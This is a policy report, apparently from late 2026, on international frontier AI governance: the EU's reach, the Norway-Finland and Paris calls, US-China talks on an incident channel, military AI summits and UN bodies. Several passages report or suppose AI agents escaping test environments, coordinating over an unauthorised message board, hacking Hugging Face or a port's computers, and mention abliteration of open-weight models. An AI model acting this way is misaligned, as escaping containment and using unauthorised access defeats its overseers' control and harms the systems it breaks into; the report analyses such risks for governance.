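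A law does not by itself make a company careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, gave failing grades to the developers xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU and has signed the code. The grades appeared before the Commission could fine anyone, so they reflect how companies behaved under the law without enforcement, and a similar result in 2027 would count much more heavily against the law.

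A rule's effect abroad also depends on whether a developer can limit compliance to one market. If OpenAI tests whether a new model can help users make biological weapons to comply with EU rules, it has also tested the model that people use in Brazil and Kenya. But a developer can label AI-generated images or filter users' requests for Europeans alone. Duties to test a model and guard it against theft are therefore the most likely to benefit other countries.

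Even these duties bind only developers that want European customers. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home can ignore them. The EU also can't use the threat of exclusion from its market if the American government already bars Europeans from buying a model. According to CSIS, the US used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, to US citizens. An attack carried out with such a model could still hit a European hospital.

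One market's rules can replace an agreement on what developers must disclose and how they must test, but they are a poor replacement for an agreement on limits. If the EU banned training models above a certain capability, a company could leave Europe and continue, and Europeans would bear the same risk with less access to the technology. Incident reports under the four laws also go to different authorities, and none of the laws gives a country such as Kenya a right to see them.

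*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes linking countries' domestic laws on frontier AI. An international agency would check each country's rules for frontier developers, and countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, this would give reluctant governments a strong reason to join. But the plan needs the support of the United States, which controls much of the chip supply and has no federal law on frontier AI for the agency to approve.

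## Coalitions that go ahead without the United States and China

A plan that depends on American support may be delayed for a long time. Some governments went ahead with two texts on frontier AI safety that neither the United States nor China had joined. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, and France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November.

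### Why willing states might act first

Negotiators who want every government to sign have to remove whatever the most reluctant government dislikes, as India's negotiators did in New Delhi. A smaller group can keep stronger wording and start work at once. If the work proves useful, other countries may join later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* says that a government may be unable to protect its own citizens without help from others. A coalition without the United States and China can give only limited help, because most of the danger comes from companies outside it. In the earlier example of three states, each state's safeguard cut the risk by the same amount, but with frontier AI, some states' safeguards would cut it far more than others'. If companies based in the coalition built one of 20 frontier models, even a perfect safeguard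 on that model would leave the other 19 as dangerous as before.

Without the United States and China, members of a coalition can still test open-weight models, agree on what counts as a serious incident, warn each other about such incidents, and protect employees who report dangers. They can also make testing a condition of selling in their markets, as the EU has done. American policy on testing changed considerably within a few months in 2026, and having standards ready would help if the American or Chinese government became more willing to use them.

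Members of these coalitions cannot inspect a training run in California or Beijing, or order it stopped. They also cannot test an unreleased model if its developer or the developer's government refuses access. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded AI Safety Connect, a forum on AI risk, told Axios (2025) that he wanted a quicker move towards global governance "with full U.S. support". No American official had spoken at the forum's event at the UN that month. A year later, AI Safety Connect supported the Paris Call although the United States had not signed it.

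Compulsory testing would also cost some willing states, such as Norway and Finland, almost nothing, because most of the companies that would pay for it are American or Chinese. An American official could therefore discount these states' support, just as it is reasonable to discount Chinese proposals that mainly burden the United States. Support from Canada, France or Britain is better evidence of a government's priorities, because each has its own AI developers.

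### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's strategy had been mostly about using AI well, but American developers' warnings about their own work alarmed its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who began telephoning other leaders about a political response. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published on 16 September, he said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had warned that they were losing control of their products. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, had all recently warned about AI. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

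Five days later, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting in New York. It gives two main reasons for acting. The first is that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards on their tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The second is that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders also wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI between countries, a concern developing countries had raised at earlier summits.

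The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. This request is stronger than anything in the Paris or New Delhi summit declarations, but it should have been addressed to governments, because companies can promise to test their models but can't make testing mandatory. The leaders did not promise to pass a law. Much of the request is already law in the EU for the largest models, but it would need new legislation in Australia or Kenya.

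The leaders also asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and help countries in every region get expertise and trusted evaluation. Governments could begin sharing reports without American or Chinese agreement. They would know only about incidents that companies disclosed or that affected their own territory, but an early warning from Singapore could still help a hospital in Spain.

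Finally, they wanted UN member states to build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. Governments had dropped risk thresholds after Seoul, so bringing thresholds back was a real change, although the leaders did not propose any levels or say who would choose them. When a model crossed a threshold, states would only have to meet, and they could then decide to do nothing.

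Both organisers went further in their remarks than the Call they had written. In the launch statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), Stubb encouraged UN members to act to create such institutions, while the Call only asks them to explore the idea. Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, but the Call doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

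The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, since the launch list has 21 national leaders.

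The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the launch list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that South Korea was missing too, and still listed France as a non-signatory on 23 September. Half of the International Network's ten members were therefore absent.

### What moved France back towards safety

France's absence from the Call for Control stood out because Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had all signed. Le Monde Informatique warned against treating a missing signature as opposition, and the French minister responsible for AI had not commented. Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety and signed a text that listed the Call among the work it built on.

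Macron delivered what TVC News called a "very pro-business message" at the Paris summit in February 2025. The French position began to change in public at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, in Évian. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) records that France brought the heads of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at that summit.

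The motive at Évian was partly competitive. According to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), leaders and executives agreed after more than two hours of talks that Western countries should jointly rein in the most capable models to hold off China. Washington had just strained relations with its allies by suspending access to Anthropic's latest models. The suspension probably mattered to France, which had long worried about depending on American technology. A government without access to a model also cannot easily check whether it is dangerous.

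In November, Macron himself gave security as the reason. He wrote that AI was advancing very quickly and that "as we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security" (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). He was presumably referring at least partly to the summer's testing incidents. But those were already public when France stayed out of the September appeal, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

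Another possible influence came in October, when a cyberattack defrosted refrigerators at about 700 French shops, spoiling food and causing fires. France publicly blamed Iran on the day of the Paris meeting. Macron's announcement did not link the attack to AI, but the attack must have made cyber sabotage more concrete for French ministers.

The November text was also easier for France to accept. It does not require testing before every release, which would apply to the French developer Mistral. It also does not propose a new international institution, though this is less likely to have been an obstacle, since France had supported two new UN bodies on AI in 2025. France could also lead an initiative by holding its own meeting, instead of joining one that Norway and Finland had written.

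France kept its earlier economic aims. On 2 December the French presidency published another appeal, this one about industry and competitiveness (Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026)). That day Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, who had both signed the safety text, chaired a European technology summit in Paris (Euronews' *Macron et le Néerlandais Jetten coprésident à Paris un sommet européen* (2026)). A day later, Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l'Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026) reported that Macron wanted Europe to invest faster to compete with the United States and China. France has therefore put severe risks back on its agenda, but it has not generally put safety ahead of growth.

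### The Paris Call, clause by clause

About 50 people joined the meeting on 9 November, in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as dangers. The February 2025 declaration had named none of them. The signatories credit earlier work, including the companies' promises in Seoul and the talks in Évian, but do not mention France's 2025 summit.

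The promises vary widely in strength, and none is legally binding. In the table, a firm commitment is a promise to do a specific thing, a qualified commitment leaves the signatory an easy way to do little, and a principle is something the signatories only recognise or acknowledge. "All" means governments, researchers and developers.

| Subject | Who | What they accept | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
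| Evaluation and risk management | All | Establish a common framework | Firm |
| Test results | All | Publish "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format | Qualified |
| Shared public repository | All | Create one, with its contents left open | Firm |
| National safety standards | All | Ensure strict compliance, with independent evaluation | Firm |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | Laws need to make clear who is responsible | Principle |
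| Disclosure | Developers | Reveal capabilities, limitations and known risks | Firm |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | Support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Qualified |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Build them for operations within their control | Firm |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | It is a risk that needs attention | Principle |
| Internal governance | Developers | Work on a clear structure with independent oversight | Qualified |
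| Information sharing and early warning | All | Commit to it, without details | Qualified |
| New mechanism for incident cooperation | All | It is worth exploring whether one would help | Principle |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer confidential channels without fear of retaliation | Firm |

The common framework would build on existing ones, with shared standards and tools that keep up with new models. The signatories recognised that the International Network could help make results comparable. This is worth doing because the network's first joint test showed how much small differences in method can affect scores. But each signatory decides which results count as "non-sensitive" and can withhold the rest, and the results that matter most, such as how much a model would actually help someone make a pathogen, are also the most sensitive.

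The effect of the commitment on national standards depends entirely on the country, although it sounds like the strictest commitment. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, signatories must already comply with the EU's AI Act. The commitment requires nothing in countries that have set no standards for frontier models. A developer could therefore keep it everywhere and still face strict rules only in Europe and a few American states.

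The promise on outside evaluation has more loopholes than any other. Developers will support evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a government institute test its models could keep this promise without changing its practice. Seven weeks earlier, the leaders who backed the Call for Control had asked for mandatory testing. The developers had to sign the Paris text too, which probably explains much of the difference.

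The shutdown promise is more demanding. Developers will put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use. American and European legislators considered a similar requirement but dropped it, so the companies have promised more than the law requires. Covering internal use is especially valuable because the summer's incidents happened during testing.

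Even so, a company could keep the Paris promise by building a switch and never using it, since the text does not specify when to shut a model down. In Seoul, companies had at least promised not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded their own limits. The Paris promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledged a related problem called "abliteration", which means altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They agreed that it was important to address this but did not agree on how.

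Macron presented better sharing of alerts as one of three priorities to which everyone had committed. The signatories called rapid alert systems essential in the text but did not set one up. They saw value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". An incident channel, through which governments agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents, needs contact points, a common definition of "serious" and a time limit for reporting. The provisions on incidents are the weakest part of the text, although a coalition could set up such a channel without the United States and China.

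The whistleblower promise is firmer, and governments can keep it without any company's consent. An employee of an American developer in London or Paris could use the promised channel to report a danger, while a colleague in San Francisco would have to rely mainly on American law for protection.

### How many signed

The first published list of endorsements, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also had ten companies and four other organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's research group LawZero. The Canadian government noted that the statement was open to new endorsements and was being updated. The Dutch government's page, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris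 Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still gave the earlier figures that evening.

Nine is the better figure for the number of countries, since it comes from a signatory government and is more recent than Canada's list. The number of companies is nine or ten. Both governments list Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia, but only Canada lists Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Sakana may have withdrawn, or someone may have removed it from the Dutch page by mistake when adding Japan.

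The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian version describes an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the host's own text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to that list. Canada probably posted an earlier draft. The addition makes little practical difference because none of the clauses sets up a way to verify anything.

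Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration of 2025 but signed this narrower text on security. That supports the idea that a similar text would have had a better chance in 2025, at least with Britain. The United States did not sign this one either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Five of the nine countries had also backed the Call for Control at its launch. The other four (Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone) had not, so 24 countries had joined at least one of the two texts. But 15 of the 20 launch countries are missing from the Dutch list, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore. The list also lacks the European Commission, whose AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers of any institution in either group. The supporters of the two texts look more like overlapping groups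 of interested governments than a single growing coalition.

### The dispute over deadlines and limits

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA said that the Paris Call was too weak to be effective. Stanciuc also noted the absence of shared risk limits. The text sets no deadlines, including for the common framework, and no level of danger at which a developer or government must act.

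In September 2025, the more ambitious Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Its supporters wanted a list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee them, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The Paris Call, signed seven weeks before the 2026 deadline, has none of the three. Gizmodo was sceptical because the campaign gave examples of possible limits but left governments the difficult part, settling the details.

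A defender of the Paris Call could answer that its signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cooperation matters more than that of most governments because they build some of the most capable models in the world. If these companies install shutdown mechanisms and reveal known risks, people in every country benefit, whether or not the United States government has signed. A treaty among the nine countries would look stronger because of its strict limits, but it would do less about those models because it would include no American companies.

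This is a good reply to the complaint about who signed, but not to the one about deadlines. The Seoul deadline made it easy to see that Mistral had failed to publish a safety framework. The Paris signatories could have promised to open their shared repository by the Geneva summit in June 2027 without settling any of the harder questions about risk.

Common limits are a harder request, because the signatories could lose customers to Google and Meta, which have not signed. Google and Meta may not object to outside checks, since both accepted independent audits in Trump's voluntary accord in September. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted those audits too, so their Paris promises on evaluation may add little to their commitments under the accord.

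The companies' leverage also depends on the American government, which can restrict who may use their models, as it did in June. If it told OpenAI not to share a test result with foreign governments, what the company signed in Paris would be of little help to those governments. The coalition can benefit from American companies' cooperation only while the American government tolerates it.

### What comes next

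The Paris signatories did not name a secretariat, schedule another meeting or assign anyone to build the repository, and the published follow-up so far consists mainly of more signatures and British plans. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

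The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain would have to persuade the two governments that the coalition had gone ahead without. It could offer them the Paris text as a starting point, including the shutdown promise that American companies have already accepted. Britain would also have to choose, as India did in New Delhi, between keeping the stronger clauses and gaining the most important signatures. It could ask the smaller group to set up its incident channel first, so that the work would continue even if the G20 agreed on much less.

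## What the United States and China have agreed

An arrangement between the United States and China would make Britain's job at the G20 easier, and the two countries have begun to make one. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents, although Donald Trump resists new limits on developers and Xi Jinping calls for international rules. Neither promise requires AI companies in either country to change what they do, which is probably a large part of why both leaders could accept them.

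### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The two presidents made more progress in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement created no legal duty and no way to check compliance.

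The understanding was also narrower than existing American policy. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. A country could let AI software interpret its radar warnings without breaking the understanding, even if the software reported a false attack to its president. The understanding still gives each side some reassurance that the other has not automated its launch orders, and each gave up almost nothing for it.

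### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI, which Bessent called successful (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026).

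China's commerce ministry described the AI part as the first such dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva. The new setting lets senior officials discuss AI regularly, but they also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

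Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. In public, the leaders sounded far apart. Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for it to remain under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) contrasted Trump's public rejection of guardrails with the private talks about them in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

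The White House announced the results on the evening of 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. Both versions describe, in almost the same words, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, so there is little doubt about what the governments agreed on these points.

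The American and Chinese versions differ in two details. The American version has the next exchange taking place "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would fit only the American version. The White House also wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text suggests that Beijing had not adopted it. If the term had its usual meaning among researchers, no incident so far would qualify for the channel.

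China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It came out a few hours before the White House announced the incident channel, but its description still fits because the governments issued separate statements.

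### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders would advance the dialogue at their next meeting, in Shenzhen, and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said they had agreed to set up the alert channel, which suggests that it was not yet working.

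Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xi's own proposal on AI was that the countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against security risks and keep AI under human control.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the most striking claim, but it came from Bessent alone. Xi's remarks on AI, as Xinhua reported them, do not mention military decisions. Bessent was in a position to know, but his account is not a Chinese commitment.

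Bessent also described the understanding in two very different ways. His first description covers "any" military decision, which would include a drone choosing a target. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Under that version, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to software. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

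The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance, an aggregator, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed to establish them. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks or in Reuters' account of Bessent's interview. Bessent was listing the trip's achievements in that interview and would have had good reason to mention such an agreement. BigGo also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their tariff truce, which Reuters described as still unsettled. Without confirmation from an official text or a major news agency, the guardrails should not be counted as an agreement.

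| Subject | American source | Chinese source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | White House | Foreign ministry | Both confirmed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | White House | State Council | Both confirmed |
| The name "super intelligence" (September 2026) | White House | None; Chinese text uses "AI" | One side only |
| Sharing of testing methods (November 2026) | Bessent, before the meeting | None | One official's expectation |
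| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent, after the meeting | None | One official's account |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | None | None | Aggregator only |

It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still due. The leaders discussed AI two days later, and either government could call that the promised exchange. But a separate working meeting of officials on testing methods or the channel has not been confirmed. Bessent did not describe one in his interview, and Xi's call for more communication was about future work.

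### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its test environment and gets into the computers of a port in Shanghai. Someone first has to notice the breach. The company may find the agent's actions in its logs, while the port's engineers may see only an intrusion from an American address.

The company then tells the US government, where officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. If it is, they tell a named office in Beijing which systems the agent reached, whether it is still active, and that nobody ordered the intrusion. The Chinese office confirms receipt and warns the port, which disconnects the affected machines. Meanwhile, the company shuts the agent down, and both governments hold off on retaliating while they investigate.

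Delay could make all this useless. California, for example, gives a developer up to 15 days to report most serious incidents. If the company takes three weeks to notice the escape and then uses the full 15 days, 36 days will pass before any official can use the line, and delivering the message within a minute will not help much. The channel would need a faster domestic reporting requirement, which the United States lacks at the federal level.

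The two governments have not published a definition of a serious incident, and they may not share one, since they mean different things by AI safety. A short list of agreed examples would help more than a general definition. The list could include an AI system copying itself to outside computers, for instance, but exclude one producing offensive text.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a useful warning may have to identify the software flaw that the agent exploited, and an intelligence service may be using the same flaw for spying. A rival would also learn something from the warning about what the model can do. Each government will therefore be tempted to report only the accidents that the other would have discovered anyway.

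The recipient may not believe even an honest message. Beijing could suspect that the "accident" was a deliberate attack, and Washington could suspect the same of a Chinese incident. Bessent has already described "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The sender can reduce this problem by including details the recipient can check for itself, such as the internet addresses the agent used and the files it left behind.

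A military hotline also depends on the other side's willingness to answer. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China declined because its leaders were angry and saw taking the call as a concession. An AI channel would be less vulnerable to such refusals if junior staff ran it, with standing orders to acknowledge every message and a regular schedule of test messages, so that answering carried no political meaning. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point in their title, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

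In mid-November, EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. In September, OpenAI had called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for reporting warnings. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether companies could use the US-China channel.

### Chip controls in the same week

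On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. Few Chinese orders were coming in, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. Stan had found in September that licensed chips were still not reaching China.

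Xi still met Trump that week and called for closer work on AI risks. Cooperation this modest can evidently survive a new round of controls, partly because breaking off the talks would not get China more chips. A deeper agreement would be harder to protect, because China has long objected to the controls and would be unlikely to accept limits on training while the controls stayed in place.

Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for a promise about who gives orders in a war, which does not depend on who has the better chips, but less plausible for the incident channel. If a Chinese developer's model escaped from a rented data centre in Malaysia, an honest report could reveal that the developer had been using chips the United States wanted to keep from it. The developer would then have a strong reason to hide the incident,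 and Beijing would have a reason to help. Both governments could reduce this risk by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, but Washington would find that hard to promise.

### Military AI and the REAIM summits

Other governments have tried to agree on military AI through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. They are separate from the AI summit series, whose Paris statement covered only civil uses. The REAIM texts are also non-binding.

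| REAIM summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

China accepted the general REAIM statement in The Hague but not the more specific text that followed. It followed the same pattern at the early AI safety summits. The Biden administration endorsed both REAIM texts, but the Trump administration declined the third about two weeks before it endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

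Endorsements fell from about 60 to 35, more than the loss of two countries can explain. Delegates in A Coruña told reporters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but unwilling to accept them if their adversaries did not. Agreement on military AI is difficult because a state that restrains itself could lose a war, and the other side may not be able to tell whether software or a soldier chose a target.

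The A Coruña principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Nine months later, according to Bessent, the United States and China, the two most important countries to refuse that text, agreed between themselves on human involvement. If so, they accepted the least demanding part. A military can satisfy a requirement for "a human being involved" by having an officer press a button, whereas testing each system and training its operators takes money and time. Because the understanding is bilateral, no other government is in a position to ask how they are applying it.

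### Do small steps build trust or replace substance?

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September agreements looked like an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized". The argument is that officials who have met several times will still know whom to call after a friendship between leaders ends. Each promise kept is also evidence about the other side's intentions, which rivals in an assurance game need. A prompt, accurate warning would be better evidence of those intentions than speeches about human control.

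Sceptics can reply that the agreements let both leaders look responsible without accepting any restraint. Trump agreed to the channel while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also holding back, although Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). The governments did not agree to ask Chinese developers to slow down too, so the companies' main worry about restraint remains. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive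 action together".

There is no sign that a better agreement was available for these small steps to replace. Trump and Xi had discussed guardrails in May without result, and the United States was already rejecting global rules before the dialogue existed. But the sceptics are right that announcements are not yet evidence of trust, since the Geneva talks of 2024 also began as a first step and no second step followed.

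The arrangement does little for other countries. Neither government has promised to tell anyone in Kenya, for example, if an escaped American agent damaged a hospital there. In September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue, which seemed closer to the American model, meant that Beijing had changed its position on global governance (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Beijing treats the bilateral talks as an addition to global rules, while Washington treats them as a way to manage a few dangers without such rules. The two governments can run a hotline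 without settling that difference, but they would have to settle it to write a treaty.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the offices that will respond on the channel and publish a list of incidents that count as serious, and neither would have to make concessions on chips or the pace of development.

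## The United Nations and rival organisations

Governments that disagree about rules for AI also disagree about where to negotiate them. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, while the United States prefers coalitions that it can shape. By late 2026 a government could take part in two new UN bodies, an organisation based in Shanghai and an American-led group on supply chains, as well as the summits and smaller coalitions. Many governments joined several of these.

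### Two bodies open to the whole UN

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments adopted the resolution by consensus, so no state, including the United States, insisted on a vote. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that a month later Michael Kratsios of the White House rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Accepting the resolution was compatible with rejecting centralized control, because neither the panel nor the dialogue can control anything.

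The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, according to UN India. The United Nations lists the co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The panel assesses evidence and publishes a report every year, but it does not make rules. In June 2026 it warned that malicious users, or AI systems acting on their own, could do catastrophic damage, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

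The panel also publishes shorter briefs, including one in September that described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief gave governments without their own testing institute an expert account of a failure at an American company about two months after it happened. But the panel cannot order companies to hand over their records, so it will usually depend on what they choose to disclose.

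The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, in Geneva or New York. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source development and the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) stresses that the UN's new AI bodies do not aim to enforce one approach on everyone.

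### Geneva, July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first full Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Almost twice as many countries attended as endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although sending a delegation commits a government to even less than endorsing a text. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty.

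The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance also ended without a joint declaration. Its co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in their own names. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw views converging. The first is that AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. The third is that human rights, and children in particular, need protection. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a good place to meet.

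None of the four areas mentions tests of frontier models, serious incidents or loss of control, although the panel had presented its preliminary report on the first day. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had argued in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology". The delegations evidently agreed more about development than about testing.

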